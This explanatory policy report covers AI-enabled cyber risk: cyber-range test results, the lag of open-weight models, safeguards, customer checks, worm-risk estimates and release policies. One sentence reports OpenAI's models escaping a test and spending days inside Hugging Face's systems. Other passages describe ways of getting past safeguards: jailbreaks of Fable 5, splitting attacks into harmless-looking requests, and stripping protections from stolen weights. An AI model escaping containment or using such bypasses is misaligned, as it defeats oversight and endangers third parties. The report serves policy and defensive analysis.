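# Policy levers for AI-enabled cyber risk: safeguards, customer checks, defender subsidies, infrastructure hardening and the pace of release

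## How AI changes cyberattacks and where policy can act

AI-enabled cyber risk is the danger that people will use AI models to break into computer systems, steal or lock data, and stop the services that depend on it. It became a pressing concern for governments in 2026, when the strongest models began to complete whole attacks on test networks without human help. The usual first response was to limit who could use those models. Policymakers have other options. AI companies can refuse or detect harmful requests, and companies that run models for others can check who their customers are. Governments can fund or require better defences, and developers and governments can change when a model is released.

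### An attack on a hospital

A hospital might let its staff log in from home through a program it bought from a software company. If the program contains a mistake that lets an outsider in without a password, that flaw is a *vulnerability*. A way of using it to attack is an *exploit*, and a change to the program that removes it is a *patch*. A flaw the software company does not yet know about is a *zero-day*, because the company has had zero days to fix it. A patch protects the hospital only once the hospital installs it, which can take weeks if staff need the program day and night.

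To extort a hospital, a criminal group has to get an exploit, break into the hospital's network, and move from machine to machine until it reaches the patient records. There it can run ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The hospital cancels operations and sends ambulances elsewhere until it has restored its files from backups, provided the attackers did not reach those too.

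AI models can now do much of the skilled work in such an attack. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by US experts, this will probably favour attackers at first. AI can easily reduce finding a flaw and writing an exploit to fewer, faster steps. It saves the hospital less work, because somebody still has to check the alert, agree with other departments on what to do, and repair a system that people are using.

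The group's capabilities depend partly on which model it can get. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable at a given time. The leading American companies keep theirs closed, meaning that customers send requests over the internet while the model's parameters (the numbers set during training) stay on computers the company controls. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The group could run such a model on its own machines or rent it from an *inference provider*, a company that sells access to AI models it runs on its own computers, whether or not it built them.

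### From April to December 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, some of which used it to look for flaws in important software. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, as AISI recalled in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told company boards to act within months. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models, according to Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after a delay. It was the first model to reach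 "Critical", the highest cyber-risk level in the company's scheme, the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported. By December a Chinese model that anyone can download performed about as well on AISI's test networks as a model Anthropic had released in June under tight control.

The newest official results for frontier models come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest *cyber range*, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The builders of AISI's earlier ranges planted a weak path for the model to find, but Zero Energy had no planted path and followed many of the practices that security specialists recommend (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.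 GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of model use, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the figures show more capability than a member of the public could get from them. There is also some doubt about how well defended a target must be to be safe. OpenAI defines "Critical" as the ability to find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a broad goal alone. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support that rating for both Astra models. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing GPT-6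 Astra*, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Both findings can be true, since a network can follow many good practices without being fully hardened. Irregular's result matters for policy because it suggests that very good defences could still stop one of the strongest models of autumn 2026.

They may not do so for long. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

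Real attacks rose later than test scores. In September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Two months later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Earlier in November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had said that the danger comes from flaws that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).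 In 2026 the hospital was therefore more likely to be attacked through an old, unpatched flaw by a group using a model somewhat behind the frontier.

### What access controls can and cannot do

An *access control* is a rule or company decision that limits use of a model to approved people or organisations, such as Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview. The US government imposed another in June, when it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Mythos model for some weeks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). In August, while OpenAI was holding Astra back, it gave vetted defenders a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions on security work, according to *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026).

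If such controls keep the best model from the criminal group but let the hospital's software supplier use it, the supplier has a chance to find and fix its flaws first. How long that chance lasts depends on *substitutes*, meaning other models or tools that give the group a comparable capability. Some substitutes come from better use of older models. Aspen Digital cites Niels Provos, who replicated findings from Mythos with models that Anthropic already sold to the public, using a *harness*, the software that connects a model to tools and lets it carry out long tasks. The group could also get around the controls by using illegally resold accounts.

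Open-weight models are the most important substitute, because no company can withdraw them or ban their users. People who run one on their own machines can also bypass its safeguards, however robust, according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The National Academies say limits on access may give defenders time but are unlikely to be "comprehensive or durable", and expect long-term security to depend more on resilience. Aspen Digital wants the US government to widen defenders' access to models instead of restricting it, arguing that attackers will use open ones anyway. That argument is weakest in the first months after a new model's release, before any open model can match it, so its strength depends heavily on how long open models take to catch up.

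### How far open-weight models lag

AISI published its first estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. For each open-weight model, the testers looked for a closed model that did about as well on the same tests, then counted the months between the two release dates. They gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. The easiest tasks suited a technically trained novice, and the eight hardest required at least ten years of experience. The testers also used cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete. This network has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On the ranges, the testers compared the average number of steps each model completed over ten runs.

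On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which had come out just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

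The shorter end of that estimate is better supported, because AISI had far more tasks than ranges and treats the ranges as weaker evidence. The estimate also applies only to the best open model. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was never at the frontier of cyber capability. The comparison included closed models only up to February 2026, so it cannot be used to predict how soon open developers would match the larger jump in April.

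Low prices are a separate worry. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A group that plans to attack hundreds of hospitals may care more about price than about a few months' lag.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gave an early indication of how far open models would match the April jump. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give a lag in months, but it reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable models completed it six or seven times. On 41 tasks that involved writing exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its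 own choosing, the most serious outcome. The leading models did so on 20 tasks on average. Open models were improving, but in July they had still not matched most of the April jump.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of that distance. It came out in October, and its weights followed in November. On three new ranges with stronger security, it performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The lag was therefore four months to the release, or five to the open weights, and AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held". Martin reports that on one range Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, and that on a harder version Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These counts are too small to show which model is better, but they put the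 two in the same class. The simulated networks had no human defenders, and neither model got through Zero Energy. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of the research organisation Epoch AI, uses a different index and finds a somewhat longer lag, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

If a lag of four to seven months also holds for GPT-6 Astra, open-weight models will match it between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, but Martin notes that the NCSC also thinks open-weight models will probably catch up during 2027 with the best closed models of December 2026. A hospital that needs a year to replace its remote-access program cannot count on controls on access to closed models to protect it in the meantime.

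### Five other levers

The harm that cyberattacks do to hospitals depends on how many groups are able and willing to attack, how many attempts they make, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and the *harm per incident*, the average loss from a successful attack. Harm per incident can be large even when an attack affects a single building. A suspected ransomware attack in December 2026 forced a Paris clinic to cancel nearly 150 operations, according to The Record. Access controls mainly limit the number of capable attackers, while the levers below also affect the other factors.

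| Lever | Who acts | On whom | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | AI developers and other inference providers | Users of the models they run | Number of attempts and their chance of success |
| Customer checks | Inference providers, by choice or under a legal duty | People and firms that buy the use of models | Number of attackers |
| Subsidies for defenders | Governments and AI companies | Hospitals, utilities, people who maintain software | Chance of success |
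| Hardening and recovery requirements | Legislators and regulators | Software makers and operators of critical infrastructure | Chance of success and harm per incident |
| Release timing | AI developers, sometimes governments | Attackers and defenders alike | Number of attackers and chance of success, for a limited time |

*Safeguards* are measures a provider uses to refuse, block, detect or punish harmful use of a model. A *know-your-customer (KYC) rule* is a legal duty to identify customers, verify who they are, assess their risk and keep records. *Hardening* means changing systems to make a breach less likely or less damaging. *Critical infrastructure* means systems whose failure would endanger health, safety or the economy, such as power, water and hospitals. A *defender-first window* is a period before a model's public release when selected defenders can use it.

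Safeguards and customer checks, like access controls, work through the company that runs the model. With an access control, the company decides in advance who may use the model. With safeguards, it can let in the general public and then judge what each user asks for and does. A customer check also leaves the model open to most people but requires them to show who they are, which deters some criminals and makes others easier to trace. Companies combine these measures. OpenAI, for instance, refuses a broader range of security requests on Astra from accounts it considers higher risk, and the model it gave to vetted defenders in August combined an access control with looser safeguards.

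None of these measures affects a criminal group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines. If the group rents the model from an inference provider instead, a customer check can still catch it. Subsidies and hardening work whichever model the attacker has, because once a hospital patches a flaw, exploits for that flaw no longer work there, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Delaying a model's release, like controlling access to it, is less effective when attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. But if defenders get access first, the patches they install during that period continue to protect them after it ends.

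## Estimating the harm that policy could prevent

Choosing between these levers requires some estimate of how much harm each could prevent. A simple starting point is to multiply the four factors behind the losses:

*expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per incident*

Expected harm is the average harm across all the ways a year might go, weighted by how likely each one is. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 criminal groups each attack four hospitals a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each successful attack costs $1 million. The groups make 4,000 attempts, 80 succeed, and the expected harm is $80 million. Now suppose that AI brings in 500 more groups, lets each group make eight attempts, and raises the success rate to 3%, while the cost of a successful attack stays the same. The groups now make 12,000 attempts, 360 succeed,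 and the expected harm is $360 million. That is 4.5 times the original figure, although no single factor more than doubled.

Halving any one factor saves $180 million, whether customer checks cut the number of groups to 750, safeguards cut attempts to four per group, patching cuts the chance of success to 1.5%, or better backups cut the average loss to $500,000. Halving a second factor saves another $90 million, and a third $45 million, because each new measure reduces only the harm that remains after the others. After two halvings, the total harm is $90 million, still above its level before AI.

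Real measures rarely halve one factor and leave the others unchanged. Suppose that half of the 1,500 groups are novices who succeed in 1% of attempts and the other half are skilled groups who succeed in 5%. The average is still 3%. A safeguard that stops every novice removes half the attackers but saves only $60 million, while one that stops every skilled group saves $300 million. Attackers also adapt. If one hospital patches quickly, they may move on to another, and the first hospital's risk then falls by more than the national total does.

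### Nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) replaced invented numbers with estimates for nine attack scenarios. SaferAI led the project, which sorts attackers on a five-level scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses the same scale and adds rough numbers of attackers from a small survey. The table lists these attacker numbers beside the nine scenarios.

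| Level | Typical attacker | Rough number worldwide | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 million | Phishing and fraudulent business email |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | Data theft with bought passwords; break-ins to sell access to other criminals |
| 3 | Well-known criminal groups | 100–1,000 | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
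| 4 | States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site; sabotage of a large one |
| 5 | The US, China, Russia and a few others | About 5 | Espionage |

For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first used incident data and one expert's review to estimate the harm in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They then broke the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, such as getting in, moving between machines and stealing data. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, which makes the overall chance very sensitive to small improvements at each step. If an attack has ten independent steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole attack works 35% of the time. At 95% per step, it works 60% of the time. A hospital that halves the attackers' chance at any one step also halves their chance overall.

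They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve test tasks of a given difficulty. The tasks came from two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles like those in security competitions, and BountyBench, which tests whether models can detect, exploit or patch 40 real flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario over two rounds, with a discussion in between. To get more estimates, the researchers also used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Finally, a computer simulation repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

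In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised expected harm above the level without AI. A model that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise it significantly further. AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, which is some reason to doubt that a policy aimed at one factor would be enough. Of the fourteen tactics in the catalogue, AI helped most with getting into systems, running malicious code and doing the final damage, though the estimates varied a lot within each tactic.

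The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, than about probabilities, and they disagreed more as the tasks got harder. The simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often much lower quantities, so their total was lower. They were also more certain of their answers. Only one of the nine scenarios allows a comparison with human experts, and people checked most of the results only for implausible values. If the simulated experts' estimates were too low in that scenario, they may also be too low in the other eight.

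Other limitations make the study's structure more useful than its numbers. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the phishing estimates rest on performance at quite different tasks. At the time of the study, the best models scored about 60% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The estimates for a model that solves every task are probably a better guide to late 2026 than the estimates for those models. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers can use all of a model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting round its safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. The results therefore describe harm without effective safeguards and cannot show how much harm safeguards would prevent. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will let experts pinpoint their disagreements.

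### When a few disasters dominate the losses

The formula suits attacks that are frequent and roughly alike, such as ransomware against hospitals. It can mislead badly when one attack might cost more than all the others together. If, besides the $360 million from ordinary attacks, there is a 5% chance each year of a single attack that costs $10 billion, the expected annual harm rises by $500 million. Most years have no such attack, so an estimate based on a typical year's incidents will miss more than half the expected harm. Customer checks that halve the number of ordinary criminal groups would save $180 million, but they might not reduce the other $500 million at all. An average also doesn't distinguish losing $500 million every year, which insurers can plan for, from losing $10 billion in a week.

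The attacks that best fit this description are *worms*, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without further help from the attacker. Two worms released in 2017 may have been the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. WannaCry, which North Korea apparently released to raise money, encrypted files on about 230,000 machines, including many in England's National Health Service. It might have spread much further, but after seven hours a researcher triggered a switch in its code that stopped most of the damage. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to companies elsewhere, such as the shipping firm Maersk. Both worms relied on hacking tools that had recently leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

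Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused roughly $1 billion to $4 billion in damage and NotPetya $3 billion to $10 billion. They lean towards the upper figure for NotPetya, mainly because of an academic study by Crosignani and colleagues, which found that eight companies outside Ukraine lost $1.8 billion and that firms buying from them lost another $7.3 billion. The true figure could be higher, because the study leaves out Ukraine, which had about three-quarters of the infections. It could be lower if, as is probable, rival companies picked up some of the lost sales.

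The WannaCry range is less reliable. The upper end assumes that each infected machine cost as much as in the NotPetya attack, although WannaCry did less damage per machine. The lower end extrapolates from the English health service's losses, for which published estimates run from £5.9 million to £92 million. Figures for older worms are even less reliable. At a US congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars for cybercrime worldwide, but estimates for single, well-known attacks vary so much that a global total can hardly be more than a rough indication of scale.

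The damage a future worm could do is even harder to estimate. Halstead and Righetti think a worst-case version of either 2017 worm could have cost about $100 billion at the time. For today they use $150 billion as a rough upper bound, partly because the insurer Lloyd's estimated that similar scenarios would cost $85 billion to $193 billion. They reject a much higher figure of $3.9 trillion, which assumes that WannaCry kept doubling at its early rate for another 13 hours, with no patches in the way, and reached 444 million machines at the same cost per machine. Defenders would have disconnected their networks long before then, and a company that has already shut down loses little more when the worm reaches its remaining computers.

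### What AI could add to the risk from worms

Halstead works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Righetti also worked there but has since moved to OpenAI. Their study, published in July 2026, covers only the economic damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines. Its total excludes harms such as the death of a patient because a hospital has lost its records.

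They changed the formula to suit rare events. Instead of counting attackers and attempts, they ask how likely it is that at least one major worm attack happens in a year. For each of the five levels of attacker, they multiply the chance that an attacker at that level is able to launch such a worm by the chance that at least one of them would be willing to. Call the result *p*₁ for level 1, *p*₂ for level 2, and so on. Then:

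*expected damage from the first major worm = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage*

The part in square brackets is the chance of an attack from at least one level. If only two levels posed any threat, with chances of 10% and 20%, the chance of an attack would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Adding the two would give 30%, which double-counts the years when both attack. With damage of $10 billion, the expected loss is $2.8 billion. The estimate stops at the first major worm because that worm would change what follows. It might frighten companies into better security or inspire imitators. The number of attackers at each level is included in "willingness", but the authors now think it should have been a separate factor.

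The hardest part of making such a worm is developing an exploit powerful enough to drive it. Before 2005 lone hackers launched worms regularly, but better security put this out of their reach, and both of the 2017 worms came from states using the NSA's leaked work. The paper's model therefore covers a scenario in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers (level 2 in the table) develop such exploits with three months of full-time effort. Unless otherwise stated, the paper's estimates assume that the AI has open weights and no safeguards. The model suggests that the expected damage from the first major worm would then rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

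The researchers also put the question directly to cybersecurity experts and to "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first wave in July and August 2025. The second wave, in December 2025 and January 2026, also had thirteen superforecasters but only four experts. The experts were whoever the researchers could easily reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the study. Respondents had no chance to discuss their answers with each other.

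| Median estimate for 2026 | Without further AI progress | If AI gives hackers this capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage: experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same: superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms: experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same: superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The two groups' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion attack differ by almost a factor of three, but both groups think AI would at least triple that chance. These answers come from the first wave, so the expert figures are medians of at most eight responses. Experts do not always give the higher numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event of some kind will kill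 at least 50 people or cost $100 billion, while experts gave 62%.

Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures of $15 billion and $10 billion implausible. Only two worms did $1 billion or more of damage between 2009 and 2025, and their combined damage averages about $1 billion a year over that period. Smaller worms are unlikely to make up the difference, since the largest attacks usually account for most of the damage. The figures are more likely high because people struggle to judge very small probabilities. Expected damage was calculated from the probabilities that respondents gave for different ranges of loss, and the median expert gave about a one in a thousand chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year. That answer alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to expected annual damage. Few people can tell a chance of one in a thousand from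 one in ten thousand, but here the difference changes the estimate by billions of dollars.

The relative increase is somewhat easier to believe than the dollar amounts. The paper gives more weight to its other estimates, which start from a lower baseline but also show AI multiplying the risk several times. But many of the same people supplied the numbers for both methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two sets of estimates were independent.

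The survey is also out of date. The respondents answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the median forecaster in either group did not expect AI to give hackers this capability before 2029. The authors now call those forecasts conservative. They do not think AI had reached this level when they wrote, since nobody had released an unprotected version of Mythos to the public, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would give hackers this capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has open weights, comes close to being such a version, but matching Mythos 5 on simulated networks does not show that it can write the kind of exploit a worm needs.

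Even a reliable estimate would not settle how much risk to accept. California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI uses its framework to track capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. Much of the harm that worries the respondents falls between the two. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose informing such thresholds with Bayesian networks, models in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Murray and colleagues also used Bayesian networks to build their nine scenarios.

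### Three ways to release a dangerous model

The most useful part of Halstead and Righetti's survey for choosing between levers is its comparison of three release policies for a model that gives hackers the capability described above. Under the first, the developer publishes the weights with no safeguards. Under the second, the developer keeps the model closed, trains it to refuse requests to find flaws or write exploits, and tries to block *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round the refusals. In this scenario, five testers cannot find a general jailbreak in a week, but ten can in two months.

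The third policy is a four-month defender-first window. Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security researchers get the model without its cyber safeguards, while the public gets the protected version. When the window ends, the developer publishes the weights, which gives everyone full access to the model.

Respondents estimated how likely a worm attack causing more than $10 billion in damage would be under the second and third policies, relative to the first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would lower the risk. Respondents agreed on little else, and some expected only a small effect. The paper concludes that there is no consensus on which policy would work best.

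Part of the disagreement over the closed model concerned who would launch the attack, a question on which the authors, the experts and the superforecasters differed substantially. Respondents generally expected safeguards to hold back hobbyists and lone professionals, but expected criminal groups and states to get past them. Safeguards could therefore prevent a great deal of harm if most of the danger comes from tens of thousands of moderately skilled hackers with little to restrain them, but much less if it comes from a handful of states.

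Many respondents also worried that a sophisticated group would steal the weights, strip out the protections and sell exploits as a service. That would undo the distinction between skilled and unskilled attackers, since the unskilled could buy what they need. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious patterns of use, but respondents noted that a criminal looking for flaws is hard to tell from a researcher doing the same.

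Participants often doubted that a four-month defender-first window would be long enough. Defenders have a huge amount of software to protect, and when a model finds thousands of flaws, they still have to work out which to fix first. Some argued that publishing the weights at the end of the window would cancel most of the benefit, because attackers could go on using the model to develop new attacks indefinitely. The paper forecasts that a capable new model will raise the risk from worms for the first two weeks to three months, because AI speeds up writing exploits and patches more than installing them. After that, according to the paper, either attackers or defenders could gain the advantage.

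Respondents were asked to assume that no open-weight model in 2026 would be meaningfully better than the best of mid-2024, which probably made the closed model look better than it would in practice. Under that assumption, a hacker whom the closed model refuses has no comparable model to use instead. In reality, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave such a hacker an alternative five months after Mythos 5 came out. Anthropic had not planned to publish any weights, but for defenders the result was closer to the third policy than to the second, with a window only a month longer than the one many respondents thought too short.

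## Safeguards run by AI providers

Suppose someone asks a closed model to find a flaw in the hospital's remote-access program and write an exploit for it. The request might come from the criminal group or from a *penetration tester*, a specialist whom the hospital pays to break in so that it can fix the weak points first. Both could type the same words, so a provider that cannot tell who is asking will either help some criminals or turn away some testers.

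### From the request to the ban

The first safeguard is the model's training. Developers write a policy on what the model should refuse and train it on examples that follow the policy. The model can judge a request only from the conversation, so it cannot check a claim that a hospital, for example, has given permission. It may also respond more to the wording of a request than to its substance. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening words. Three frontier models refused one and complied with the other.

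*Classifiers* are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation and can block either. Anthropic trains the classifiers on its public Fable models to sort security requests into four categories. They are meant to block everything in the "prohibited" category, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water supply. "High-risk dual use" covers work that professionals do every day but that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, including penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic blocks this too, even when the request comes from a hospital's own tester, because only context separates legitimate requests from harmful ones and it does not yet have good enough ways to limit access to known defenders. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other available models can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.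 They are meant to allow everything in the "benign" category, which includes fixing known flaws, analysing logs and responding to an attack.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin", which means that a request has to look very clearly safe to be allowed. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model because Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, and only the safeguards make it suitable for the public. When a classifier blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

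An attacker can also divide an operation into many small requests that each look harmless. Providers therefore monitor patterns across an account's activity, often after it has taken place. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, and it believed a Chinese state group was responsible. Linder and colleagues cite this case as evidence that judging requests one at a time is not enough. But the activity on a penetration tester's account also shows a whole attack, because testers are hired to carry out attacks.

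When a case remains unclear, human reviewers can read the flagged conversations, look up the customer's employer and ask for proof that the hospital agreed to the test. They can suspend the account if they decide the user is an attacker, although the attacker may open another or buy resold access. Sharing information about attackers and their methods, known as threat intelligence, helps other companies recognise the same group if it moves to their services. After the US government restricted its models in June 2026, Anthropic promised to tell officials promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give them its threat reports before publication.

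### Why most flagged users are innocent

Three measures show how well these safeguards work: the share of misuse they miss, the share of legitimate use they wrongly block, and how long the provider takes to stop an account used for misuse. The first two depend on the classifier threshold the provider sets, since a stricter threshold lets through less misuse but blocks more legitimate use.

Even a very accurate classifier will flag mostly legitimate requests if misuse is rare. In an invented example, a provider receives a million security-related requests a day, and one in a thousand is an attempt at misuse. A classifier that catches 99% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate requests would flag 990 attempts at misuse and 9,990 legitimate requests each day.

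| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate use | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 10,980 flags, or 9%, are correct. If misuse were ten times rarer, about 1% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A provider that banned every flagged user would mostly ban innocent customers, but checking each flag by hand would be expensive. At ten minutes a flag, the provider in the example would need about 230 reviewers working eight-hour days.

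A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another test with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged requests, would leave about 980 cases of misuse and 100 legitimate requests, so 91% of the remaining flags would be correct. In practice the mistakes overlap. Whatever led the first classifier to flag a penetration tester will probably lead the second to do the same, and the people whom both wrongly flag will often be the defenders who most need the model.

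Delays in banning accounts matter more as attacks get faster. A classifier can act during the conversation, but an investigation takes longer. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the 2025 spying campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on AISI's Zero Energy network took just over five hours, so an attacker whose account stays open for a day could complete a similar attack.

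### What the 2026 figures show

The most detailed public figures on how often safeguards miss misuse are for Fable 5. SC Media, citing Anthropic's June announcement, reported that Fable 5's safeguards blocked every offensive task in tests that made no attempt to evade them. In a harder Anthropic test, an automated attacker had 400 turns and could step back whenever a safeguard blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen anyone get past its live system's safeguards on more complex and realistic ones.

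A success rate of 5.4% is low for one attempt, but if each attempt had that chance independently of the others, someone who made 20 would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking is therefore much more effective when the provider also suspends accounts that keep trying.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release on 9 June. Their report led to the US export controls that took the model offline for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic, the method got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless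 coding work. Anthropic reports that CAISI, a government agency, tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong", but its summary of the agency's view gives no error rates.

The dispute was partly about how serious the bypass was, which the industry had no agreed way to judge. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4, drafted with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities that their existing tools lack, works on many kinds of task, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to find. If it adds nothing to existing tools, it scores 0 whatever its other features. A jailbreak can therefore become less serious over time. One that led a model to discover the Log4Shell flaw would have been severe in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would score 0 now that every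 scanner detects it. Bypasses of closed models would also score lower as open-weight models catch up.

Figures on wrongful blocking are harder to interpret. The Decoder reported that Fable 5's classifiers left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK understood Anthropic to have reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the safeguards significantly more often in their team's tests. Both accounts can be right, because a share of all sessions is not a false-positive rate. If ten of every hundred sessions concerned security, and all five blocked sessions were among them, half of the security sessions would be blocked.

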